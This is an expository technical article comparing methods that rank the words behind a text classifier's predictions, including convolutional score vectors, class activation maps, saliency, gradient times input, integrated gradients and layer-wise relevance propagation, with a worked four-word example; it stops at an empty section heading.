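# Ranking the words behind a text classifier's predictions: weight-based and gradient-based methods compared with TF-IDF and softmax-weight baselines

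## Text classifiers and what a word ranking claims

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes. It might sort film reviews into positive and negative, emails into spam and the rest, or news stories into topics. It learns the task from labelled examples, and stores what it learns as a large collection of numbers that a human reader can't interpret. A common way to explain its decisions is to give each word a score, called an attribution, for how much it counts for or against a class, and then list the k highest-scoring words, called the top-k words. For a negative review, the list might begin with "dull", "mess" and "boring".

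Such a list can't be checked against a correct answer, because nobody knows in advance which words a trained network relied on. The methods for finding out often produce conflicting results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order. How a word enters a prediction helps explain these disagreements.

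### A small convolutional network

Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, described a simple network that later studies of word scores adopted. It first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of numbers (300 in Kim's case). Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. Kim started from vectors that other researchers had trained on 100 billion words of Google News. Words with similar contexts can still differ in sentiment, and in those vectors the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good". When Kim let training on film reviews adjust the vectors, the nearest neighbour became "terrible".

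The network then applies filters. A filter is a small set of learned weights that slides over consecutive word vectors and gives one value per position. For a window of $h$ words starting at position $i$, the value is

$$c_i = f(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1} + b),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1}$ stands for the $h$ word vectors joined end to end, $\mathbf{w}$ for the filter's weights and $b$ for a constant, the bias. The function $f$ is usually the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Kim used windows of three, four and five words, with 100 filters for each.

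A filter produces more values for a long review than for a short one. Pooling brings every text to the same size by reducing each filter's values over all positions to one number. Kim kept the maximum. The usual alternative is the average, and Yuan, Wu and Xiang (2017) tried both in *Task-specific Word Identification from Short Texts Using a Convolutional Neural Network*. Each class has its own weight for each pooled feature, and the weighted sum is the logit, the raw score for the class. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. On SST-2, a benchmark of film-review sentences with positive and negative labels, Kim's best variant reached 88.1% accuracy.

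Two features make this design unusually easy to inspect, and Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) rely on both in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*. The last layer is linear, so one can read off exactly how much a pooled feature adds to a logit. They note that this is much harder when the network ends in non-linear layers. Before the ReLU, a filter's value for a phrase is a sum with one term per word. In one filter of their network for electronics reviews, "is extremely useful" scored 2.30 + 3.24 + 3.96 = 9.50. Replacing "extremely" with "not" changed the middle term to −3.40 and lowered the total to 2.86.

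In practice, transformers have largely replaced these networks. A transformer has several layers, each of which recomputes every word's vector from the vectors of the other words. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, dates the dominance of transformer encoders in text classification to BERT, an early example. In tests on four benchmarks, BERT-family encoders trained further on each task matched and often beat two prompted large language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Both language models now have stronger successors, so the accuracy comparison may have shifted. The speed gap is less likely to have closed, since *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports 0.02 seconds per text for a BERT-like model that was also among the most accurate on parliamentary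 speeches.

Word scores are still easiest to trace in the older architecture, the convolutional network. When its filters cover one word at a time, the words do not mix until pooling, so one can follow each of them by hand. In a transformer, the vector at the position of "dull" has taken in information from the whole sentence by the last layer, and it is no longer obvious which part of the logit belongs to "dull".

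### A worked example

Suppose, for example, that a small network reads the four-word review "great cast dull plot" and represents each word as a vector of two numbers. It has two one-word filters, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with ReLU and no bias. The first filter picks out the first number of each vector, the second picks out the second number, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

| Word | Word vector | Filter (1, 0) | Filter (0, 1) |
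|---|---|---|---|
| great | (3, −1) | 3 | 0 |
| cast | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| dull | (−1, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| plot | (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.75 |

With average pooling, the pooled features are 1 and 0.75. The softmax weights are (2, −1) for the positive class and (0, 0) for the negative class. The positive logit is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.75 = 1.25 and the negative logit is 0, so the probability of "positive" is $e^{1.25}/(e^{1.25}+1)$, about 0.78. Max pooling would give features of 3 and 2, a positive logit of 4 and a probability of about 0.98. "Cast" would no longer affect the prediction, because "great" and "dull" have the larger values.

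Both filters give "plot" zero, so it adds nothing to either sum, and replacing it with a vector of zeros leaves the logit at 1.25. Deleting the word shortens the text to three words, which raises the averages to 4/3 and 1 and the logit to about 1.67. By that measure, "plot" lowered the logit. Both results are correct, but they rest on different definitions of a word's absence. Sarpong and Commey's central claim about attribution is that every method makes some such choice, and that a score means little to a reader who does not know which one.

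The choice matters a great deal for LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that query a network on altered texts and need no access to its weights. LIME runs the model on many copies of a text with words missing, fits a simple linear model to the results, and uses the linear model's weights as the word scores. SHAP also hides different sets of words, and scores each word by its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the words could be added. The main methods compared here instead use the classifier's weights or its gradients, which measure how fast a class score changes as a word's vector changes.

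### One text or a whole class, the model or the language

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish explaining a prediction, which concerns one text, from explaining a model, which concerns everything it has learned. "Dull" may be the word that counts most against one review, but a list of words for the negative class has to hold over thousands of reviews, where the same word can play different roles. Jacovi and colleagues trained a network on Yelp reviews, and one of its filters for the positive class responded strongly to "go wrong". Yelp reviewers nearly always write the phrase as "can't go wrong" or "won't go wrong", so it belongs on a list of the phrases this network counts as praise. But it would be a poor guide to a review of a restaurant where things did go wrong.

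A word ranking may show which words the model used, or which words in the language indicate the class. Yuan and colleagues used theirs for both purposes. They wanted dictionaries of words typical of racist and sexist tweets, and they also offered their score vectors, which combine filter values with softmax weights, as a way to understand the network.

The two aims can require different lists. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed this with two versions of SHAP on tabular data. One version breaks the correlations between features when it hides some of them, and the other preserves those correlations. They trained a linear model to predict deaths, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but leaving out body mass index. The first version gave body mass index a score of zero, which is correct if the aim is to explain the model.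 The second gave it some importance because it correlates with features the model uses.

Which behaviour is better depends on the user. In a loan example, Chen and colleagues reset each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, one after another, and the predicted risk of default fell much further with the ranking that ignored correlations. A rejected applicant needs that ranking because the bank will apply that particular model. When they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the ranking that respected correlations recovered more of those 40. This suits a biologist, who doesn't care which of two correlated genes a given model happens to use. The distinction is still in use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes both versions on US census data and describes them in the same terms.

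Text is full of such correlations. Suppose that reviewers who write "dull" also tend to write "plodding". A classifier can then rely on "dull" alone and give "plodding" no weight. Someone checking the classifier should see "plodding" at zero, but someone compiling a dictionary of negative words would want it near the top. Chen and colleagues think that being true to the model is right for most explanations of AI systems, where the model is the thing to explain. The drawback is that breaking correlations means running the model on inputs that would never occur, and a review with half its words missing is often such an input.

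### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to stop conflating faithfulness and plausibility, two criteria that earlier work had used to judge explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, which in practice means how well it matches their expectations. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

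An explanation that lists "go wrong" as a sign of praise is faithful to the Yelp network but not very plausible. A plausible explanation that is unfaithful is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that reads well but has little to do with how the program reached its result. The judge has no way to notice this, so Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinion of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong about some inputs, and a single counterexample is little evidence of whether it is good enough to use.

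*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) applies the same two terms to current language models and adds a third, utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals.

Plausibility also differs from being true to the data. If most reviews that mention a certain director are negative, the director's name marks the negative class in that collection. A ranking faithful to the collection would therefore include the name, even though most readers wouldn't list it if asked for negative words.

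### From images to words

Ranking parts of an input by gradients came to text from computer vision. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would give the ranking. A deep network is nonlinear, but a linear function approximates its score near any given image, and the gradient gives the weights of that function. They took the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel and called the result a saliency map. The paper also describes a separate technique for generating an artificial image with a high score for a class, so it already separated explaining one input from explaining a class.

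Their network was trained only on labels for whole images, yet the maps showed roughly where the objects were. In a public competition on locating objects, boxes drawn from the maps had an error rate of 46.4%. The winning system, which had more detailed training data, had an error rate of 29.9%.

Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, applied the method to film reviews. They scored words by gradient size, scored sentences in a similar way, and used the top sentences as a summary. To test the summaries, they trained a second, much simpler classifier on full reviews. It classified 83.0% of reviews correctly from the full text, 82.7% from only the top fifth of the sentences, and 73.2% from a random fifth, so the chosen sentences carried the sentiment. This is good evidence about the language of reviews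 but weaker evidence about the network, because any tool that found opinionated sentences would have passed the same test.

A year later, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied saliency to recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. For "I hate the movie", all three of their networks gave "hate" the highest saliency. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", saliency in the simplest network fell almost entirely on the second clause. Yet that network classified the whole sentence as very negative and confidently classified the second clause alone as positive, so the first clause must have decided the outcome despite its low saliency. Li and colleagues attributed this to the gradient being only a rough approximation for a highly non-linear network.

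## Scoring words from the classifier's own weights

When a classifier ends in a linear layer, that layer's weights provide a more direct way to score words than the gradient. A word's score is the sum of its filter values, each multiplied by the last layer's weight for that filter. Computing the scores takes a single run of the network, and under some conditions they account for the logit exactly.

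### From image maps to score vectors

The calculation comes from computer vision. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) took several image classifiers and replaced the layers between the last convolution and the output with average pooling and one linear layer. Each filter gives a value at every location in the image. For each location, they multiplied these values by the filters' weights for a class and summed the results. They called the resulting grid of scores a class activation map and showed that its entries add up to the class score.

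The maps located objects better than gradients did. With the GoogLeNet architecture, boxes drawn from the maps had an error rate of 43.0%, compared with 50.6% for boxes drawn from gradients. But the modification lowered most networks' classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues did the same for text. They describe the two problems as similar in principle, with one obstacle: a patch of an image can be an object, but an arbitrary patch of a table of word vectors isn't a word. Their filters therefore cover one whole word vector at a time, so that each position is one word. The procedure has four steps:

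1. Train a network with one-word filters on labelled texts. They used 100 filters.
2. Run the network on a text and record $v_i(j)$, the value of filter $i$ at word $j$, before pooling.
3. For the text's class $c$, multiply each value by $u_{ic}$, the softmax weight of filter $i$ for that class, and sum over the $m$ filters:

$$s_c(j) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_{ic}\, v_i(j).$$

4. List the $k$ words with the highest scores.

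The list of scores for a text is its score vector. The classifier's weights for the positive class are (2, −1). In the example review "great cast dull plot", "great" has filter values 3 and 0, so it scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 0 = 6. "Cast" scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, "dull" scores −2 and "plot" scores 0.

Yuan and colleagues justify the formula by saying that $u_{ic}$ measures how much a filter's pooled value matters for the class, so it can also weight the filter's values at individual words. How well this works depends on the pooling.

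### When the scores add up to the logit

With average pooling, the step from pooled values to single words is exact. For a text of $n$ words, and leaving out any constant in the last layer, the logit is

$$z_c = \sum_i u_{ic}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_j v_i(j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \sum_i u_{ic}\, v_i(j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_c(j).$$

The logit is the mean of the word scores. In the example, the four scores sum to 5, so the positive logit is 5/4, or 1.25. A constant in the last layer would not be part of any word's score. Zhou and colleagues set theirs to zero because it made little difference to accuracy.

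The scores also show how removing a word changes the logit. Replacing "great" with a vector of zeros lowers the logit by 6/4, from 1.25 to −0.25. Deleting "great" lowers it slightly further, to −0.33, the mean score of the remaining three words. Both methods rank the words in the same order, so the top-k words are the same, but the sign of a word's effect can differ. Deletion lowers the logit only if the word's score is above the mean. "Cast" has a positive score of 1, yet deleting it raises the logit from 1.25 to 1.33. Anyone who colours words by whether they count for or against a class therefore has to choose between zeroing and deletion.

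With max pooling, the word scores no longer add up to the logit. The positive logit is 4, which is 6 from "great" plus −2 from "dull". The formula still gives "cast" a score of 1, although neither of its filter values reached the output. Yuan and colleagues used the same formula for both kinds of pooling, so many of their scores for max-pooling networks include filter values that did not reach the output.

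One repair is to count only the values that max pooling selects. Schmaltz (2019), in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, traces each product of a weight and a pooled value back to the words it came from. In the example this gives "great" 6, "dull" −2 and the other two words 0, which adds up to 4. These scores divide up the logit correctly, but they don't predict the effect of removing a word, because the filter's next-highest value then becomes its maximum. If zeros replace "great", the first filter's maximum drops from 3 to 1, the value for "cast", and the logit falls by 4 instead of 6. The score of 1 that "cast" had before the repair is the logit that would remain if both "great" and "dull" were gone.

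Pooling also affects what a network learns. Zhou and colleagues argue that a network with average pooling does best by finding every part of an object, since each low value pulls the average down, while one with max pooling needs only the most telling part. In their tests the two classified images about equally well, but average pooling located objects slightly better (56.4% error against 57.8%, counting only the top prediction). Yuan and colleagues give a similar explanation for text, where average pooling produced more accurate word lists even though max pooling classified slightly better.

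### Softmax weights are not unique

Even exact scores have a flaw. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, because adding the same number to all of them multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. So one can add any set of numbers to the weights of every class without changing a single probability. The word scores do change, as the example shows when the same pair of numbers is added to the weights of both classes:

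| Word | Positive score, original weights | After adding (−2, 1) | After adding (−4, 2) | Positive minus negative score, in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 6 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| cast | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| plot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Adding (−2, 1) turns the positive weights into (0, 0), so every word scores zero for the positive class. Adding (−4, 2) makes "dull" the top positive word. All three networks give the review the same probability of being positive, 0.78, and their probabilities also match on every other text.

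Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, describe both effects in image classifiers. A shift in one filter's weights brightens or dims the map wherever that filter has large values, and a large enough shift reverses the sign of the filter's contribution. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove more generally that adding any single map to every class's map leaves the probabilities unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that this weakness can be exploited. A small change to a network made Grad-CAM, a gradient-based relative of class activation maps, fail to locate a soccer ball, while the network's output stayed the same. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that gradients of a single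 logit have the same weakness, since adding one function of the input to all logits can change those gradients arbitrarily.

The remedy is to score a word by the difference between two classes. Any shared shift cancels, as the last column of the table shows. With more than two classes there is a choice of what to subtract. Setpal and Liu either compare the class with each rival in turn or subtract the average over all classes. The comparisons with each rival determine the probability completely. For a text classifier with average pooling and no constant in the last layer, their result becomes

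$$p_c = \left(\sum_{c'} \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \big(s_c(j)-s_{c'}(j)\big)\Big)\right)^{-1}.$$

For the example this is $1/(1+e^{-1.25})$, or 0.78. Subtracting the average gives one convenient list per class, but it can hide which other classes a word helps to rule out. In a news classifier, "goal" might separate sport from politics very well but do little to separate football from hockey.

It is less clear how much harm the flaw does in networks that nobody has tampered with. For each filter, the gradients of the usual training loss with respect to the classes' weights sum to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the sum of those weights at its random starting value. If a two-class network starts with small weights, the two classes' weights end up nearly equal and opposite, and the scores for a single class are about half the difference scores, in nearly the same order. This may be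 why Yuan and colleagues got sensible lists without subtracting. The subtraction takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to depend on favorable starting weights instead.

Oh and Noh instead trained a second output layer that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, which avoids the shared shift, and drew the maps from that layer. They measured how far the predicted class's score fell when only the highlighted parts of an image remained. For class activation maps on bird photographs, the average fall shrank from 44.2% to 13.9% with one network. With another network, on photographs of cars, it grew from 31.5% to 43.6%. A further drawback is that the new maps describe the second layer, while the original layer still makes the predictions.

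### Filters that cover several words

One-word filters make scoring easy but limit what the network can learn. With average pooling, "not" has the same effect on the sum of scores wherever it appears, so the network can't learn that it reverses the meaning of "useful" but not of "dull". Wider filters can learn this, and the networks of Kim and of Jacovi and colleagues use them. However, a wider filter computes its value from a phrase, so the score applies to the whole phrase rather than to a single word.

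For some purposes, phrases are more useful than single words. With two-word filters, Yuan and colleagues found phrases such as "gender bias" and "black judge" in tweets about sexism and racism. If all the filters have the same width and the network uses average pooling, the phrase scores still average to the logit. Getting word scores requires dividing each phrase's score among its words, which can be done in several ways.

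A filter's value is a sum of terms, one per word. Jacovi and colleagues use these terms and call the part of the filter behind each one a slot. For "is not useful", the slots give "is" 2.30, "not" −3.40 and "useful" 3.96, for a total of 2.86. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, turn such terms into shares of the total, a step they call convolution attribution. They then apply the shares to the values that survived max pooling and multiply by the class weights. Schmaltz's method gives each of the three words the full 2.86, so "not" appears to support the same class as "useful", and the scores add up to three times the pooled value.

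The slots seem the best guide here, because they show that "not" works against the other two words. Turning them into shares is risky when the words nearly cancel, because the total is then close to zero and the shares become enormous. A filter with a constant term can turn these into enormous scores. Cheng and colleagues guard against the extreme case by splitting the value equally when the total falls below a small threshold, so a tiny change in the text can switch a word from a huge score to a moderate one.

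Cheng and colleagues support the method only with case studies. On a dataset of questions sorted by the type of answer they call for, the phrase "how long" alone accounted for a prediction of "number" made with over 99% confidence. Less confident predictions often relied on poor evidence, such as the phrase "what is the" for a prediction of "number". The researchers could then search the training data for the questions from which the network had learned this association. Finding bad rules this way is a practical use of word scores, but a few examples aren't enough to determine how often the scores are right.

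Slot scores also show why it is unwise to rank words by a filter's weights alone. Jacovi and colleagues examined one filter that responded most strongly to phrases such as "still working perfect". In its third slot, "perfect" scored 3.62, but "cm" scored 3.61 and "england" 3.09. These words rarely or never appear beside other high-scoring words, so their scores never reach the output and training doesn't correct them. On average, the highest-scoring phrase in real text scored about 30% less than the highest-scoring phrase that could be assembled from the vocabulary. A ranking should therefore start from phrases that occur in real text.

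### Phrases that win by default

Max pooling selects the highest-scoring phrase for every filter, even when nothing in the text matches the filter well. Jacovi and colleagues call a selected phrase deliberate if the filter gives it a high score, and accidental if it was selected only because everything else scored lower. An explanation that lists every selected phrase will contain many accidental ones. For example, in a positive review of a product that "offers good protection", one of the filters for the negative class selected "good protection".

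To separate the two kinds, they assigned each filter to the class for which its softmax weight was highest. They then looked for the lowest threshold above which the network predicted that class at least 75% of the time. As a test, they set every pooled value below its filter's threshold to zero. This discarded about 44% of the pooled values on a set of film reviews, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its values, so the network had hardly been using it.

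This is better evidence than a list of plausible phrases, because it shows that the network can do without what the explanation leaves out. But the evidence applies to the pooled values as a group, and a single value below the threshold could still change a close decision. The 75% figure was a rule of thumb, and Jacovi and colleagues note that the right level depends on the model and the data.

A word can also matter by keeping a phrase from winning. If "not" lowers the value of "is not useful" enough that another phrase wins, a method that counts only winning phrases gives "not" no score, even though it changed the result. Jacovi and colleagues look for such cases by comparing high-scoring phrases with low-scoring ones that differ in a single word. They mark a phrase if it would have passed the threshold without its negative slot. The explanation then includes a phrase that would have counted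 if one word had been different, which a list of top-k words could not show.

### Deconvolution saliency

Another way to get from filters back to words is to run the convolution in reverse. In *Text Deconvolution Saliency (TDS)*, Vanni, Ducoffe and colleagues (2018) take the filter values before pooling and project them through the filters' weights into the space of word vectors. This gives each word a vector, whose entries they sum to get the word's score. They wanted the scores to reveal linguistic patterns that word counts miss, and compared them with z-scores, which measure whether a word is unusually frequent in one class.

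The z-scores for one film review suggested it was positive, largely because "and" is more common in positive reviews. The network correctly classified the review as negative, and the saliency scores highlighted passages around "and if i am being honest" and "fell asleep". Vanni and colleagues chose to present only cases where z-scores failed and their own method succeeded, so the examples show what the method can find but not how often it does so.

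The score isn't specific to any class, because it doesn't use the softmax weights. In "great cast dull plot", the projection gives "great" a score of 3, "cast" 2, "dull" 2 and "plot" 0. "Dull" and "cast" are tied, although "dull" is the only word that counts against the positive class. *From text saliency to linguistic objects* (Vanni, Corneli and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in a network that identified which US president had given a speech. "Poverty" scored highly in a speech that the network correctly attributed to Donald Trump. But Trump uses the word less than other presidents in the collection do, it is typical of Lyndon Johnson, and LIME gave it a negative score for Trump.

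Summing the entries of a word vector is also arbitrary in much the same way as the softmax weights are. Reversing the sign of the first number in every word vector and every filter of the example leaves all the filter values and predictions unchanged, but it changes the saliency of "great" from 3 to −3.

The 2020 version replaces the arbitrary plain sum with the network's later layers. It passes each word's projected vector through the part of those layers that applies to that word's position, which gives one signed score per class. With this change, "poverty" counted slightly against Trump. The method also takes much less computation than LIME. However, the later layers contain a ReLU, so the scores need not add up to the logit. Each score is in effect the logit the network would give if the projected vectors of all the other words were zero, so it leaves out any effect that depends on two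 words together.

### Transformers

All these methods assume that a value at one position belongs to the word or phrase there. In a transformer this holds only at the input. Each layer computes a new vector for position $i$ by taking a weighted sum over all positions,

$$\tilde{A}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, V(A_j),$$

where $A_j$ is the previous vector at position $j$, $V$ is a learned transformation, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, called attention, themselves depend on the text. The layer then adds the old vector at position $i$ back in, so some trace of the original word survives. BERT's standard version repeats this twelve times.

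One can still compute a score vector by putting average pooling and a linear layer on top. The scores will average to the logit as before, but they belong to positions rather than words. Many transformer classifiers instead pass only the vector of a special marker at the start of the text to the last layer, so a score vector would have a single entry, equal to the whole logit.

Scores for positions can still be useful. Schmaltz placed a convolutional layer on top of BERT, trained it to recognise sentences with grammatical errors, and used the difference between its scores for the two classes to find the faulty words. This worked well, which suggests that the vectors kept enough information about their own words for that task. But he warns against treating the scores as a formal explanation of the model, because modern networks have many parameters whose values the data do not determine.

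Methods designed for transformers usually return to using gradients. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, describe the earlier AttCAT as the first method to adapt Grad-CAM to these text classifiers. AttCAT multiplies the vector at each position by the gradient of the class score and combines the results from all layers. It failed to pick out "slow" in the review "It is very slow", which BERT classified as negative. Han and colleagues attribute this failure to parts of each vector that are unrelated to the class. Their own method first subtracts the vectors of a reference text that the network considers very unlikely to belong to that class, then multiplies by the gradient and by the attention each position receives. It repeats this with 30 references per class.

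In tests on four sets of reviews, the method was better than its competitors at identifying words whose removal changed BERT's predictions. References from other classes worked better than references from the same class, which supports the idea behind the subtraction. But the comparison with other methods favors this one, because it selects its scores by nearly the same test used to evaluate them. Before averaging its 30 sets of scores, it removes the top words for each set in turn and keeps only the sets for which this lowers the prediction most.

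## Scoring words with gradients

When the layers of a network mix words together, filter values no longer correspond to single words. The gradient still measures how the logit responds to each word's vector, and several methods turn it into word scores, but their results can conflict. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a film-review sentence classified by BERT. The word "eastwood" had the highest score by gradient length, the lowest by gradient times input, and a middling one by integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the network relied on names to classify reviews could not tell from these scores whether it did.

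### Saliency

Let $z_c$ be the logit for class $c$ and $x_j$ the vector of word $j$. The gradient $g_j = \partial z_c/\partial x_j$ has one number for each entry of the word vector. For text, saliency is usually the length of this gradient:

$$\|g_j\| = \sqrt{\sum_d \left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_{jd}}\right)^2}.$$

In the example review with average pooling, each word's gradient is the softmax weights (2, −1) divided by four, the number of words, which gives (0.5, −0.25). The ReLU sets an entry to zero wherever its filter is inactive.

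| Word | Word vector | Gradient | Saliency | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | (3, −1) | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| cast | (1, 1) | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| dull | (−1, 2) | (0, −0.25) | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| plot | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Saliency ranks "cast" first. Both filters respond to "cast", one raising the logit and the other lowering it, and the gradient's length adds these effects instead of letting them cancel. Saliency also doesn't reflect that "great" activates the first filter three times as strongly as "cast" does. With max pooling, the order looks more sensible. "Great" has a saliency of 2, "dull" has 1 and the other words have 0. But these scores don't show that "dull" counts against the positive class.

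Saliency also depends on the scale of the word vectors. If we divide the second number of every vector by four and multiply the second filter's weight by four, every prediction stays the same, but the saliency of "dull" rises to 1, twice that of "great".

A gradient measures how sensitive a prediction is to a small change in a word, not how much the word contributed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference by forecasting someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The second investment has a much larger gradient. But if the person put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the total and the second for 10,000. Multiplying each gradient by the sum invested gives these amounts.

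### Gradient times input

For words, the same step is a dot product of the gradient with the word's vector:

$$r_j = x_j \cdot g_j = \sum_d x_{jd}\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_{jd}}.$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes multiplying the gradient by the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if zeros replaced the input. The scores can be positive or negative, and they don't depend on the scale of the word vectors, because rescaling an entry changes its gradient by the inverse factor.

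The last column of the table is the score vector of Yuan and colleagues divided by four. If filter $i$ covers one word, has no constant and is active at word $j$, then the gradient through it is the class weight times the filter's weights, divided by the number of words. The dot product of the filter's weights with $x_j$ is the filter's value, so score vectors are a special case of gradient times input. With max pooling, gradient times input gives the same scores as counting only the values that max pooling selects.

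Gradient times input also divides a longer phrase's score among its words. Each word's share is its own slot's term multiplied by the class weight.

The method fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-line example:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x).$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$, the gradient and the score are both zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1. Similarly, when a review contains more praise than it takes to bring the network to its maximum output, each word of praise can get a score near zero.

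Shrikumar and colleagues found a comparable failure in a network for DNA, which is also a sequence of symbols. The network had to recognise sequences that contained both "GATA" and "CAGATG". In their example sequence, gradient times input missed "GATA". Their method, DeepLIFT, compares every unit's value with its value on a reference input, and it found both patterns.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with plateaus by averaging the gradient along a straight path. The path starts at a reference input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, and ends at the real input:

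$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\cdot\int_0^1 g_j\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

In the one-line example, the output has a slope of 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and a slope of 0 over the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

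A program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, which usually comes within 5% of the right total. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system. Sarpong and Commey point out that gradient times input amounts to the one-step version with a reference of zero.

One of their tests used Kim's architecture to sort questions about tables by the kind of answer required. The scores confirmed familiar rules, such as "how many" for a number, and suggested new ones, such as "total number". They also showed that the network treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, a shortcut its developers would want to know about.

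The vector halfway along the path from zero to "dull" is not the vector of any word, so the network's behaviour there may have little to do with how it processes text. The method also has to divide credit between inputs that work together, and there is no uniquely right way to do so. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3, integrated gradients from zero give all the credit to $x_1$, because it is smaller all along the path. SHAP averages over orderings of the inputs and gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these results is somewhat subjective.

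### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the logit itself, layer by layer. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) applied LRP, previously used on images, to a text network like Kim's that sorted newsgroup posts by topic.

The procedure starts at the output, where the chosen class has a relevance equal to its logit and the other classes have none. Each unit $k$ then divides its relevance $R_k$ among the $m$ units below it, in proportion to what they contributed:

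$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{ik}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'k}}\,R_k, \qquad z_{ik} = a_i w_{ik} + \frac{b_k \pm \varepsilon}{m}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the value of the lower unit, $w_{ik}$ is the weight between the two units, and $b_k$ is the upper unit's constant. The stabiliser $\varepsilon$, which Arras and colleagues set to 0.01, has the same sign as the upper unit's value and keeps the denominator from getting close to zero. Each unit adds up the shares it receives from the units above it.

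At max pooling, all of a filter's relevance goes to the position with the highest value (the winner-take-all rule). At the convolution, the proportional rule is used again to divide that relevance among all the word-vector entries in the filter's window. A word's score is the sum of the relevance of its entries.

The shares add up to one at every step, so no relevance appears or disappears on the way down:

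$$\sum_{\text{words}} R = \sum_{\text{filter values}} R = \sum_{\text{pooled features}} R = z_c.$$

The example with average pooling illustrates this conservation principle. Its logit of 1.25 is the sum of 2 from the first pooled feature and −0.75 from the second. The first filter had values of 3 for "great" and 1 for "cast", so the 2 splits into 1.5 for "great" and 0.5 for "cast". The second had values of 1 for "cast" and 2 for "dull", so the −0.75 splits into −0.25 for "cast" and −0.5 for "dull". "Cast" gets 0.25 in total, and all four scores match gradient times input.

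Conservation is a weak guarantee, however, because a method that gave each of four words a quarter of the logit would also satisfy it. The proportional rule also needs to divide the logit sensibly, and the best evidence from Arras and colleagues that it does is a set of word-deletion tests in which LRP beat saliency.

### Why three of the methods can agree

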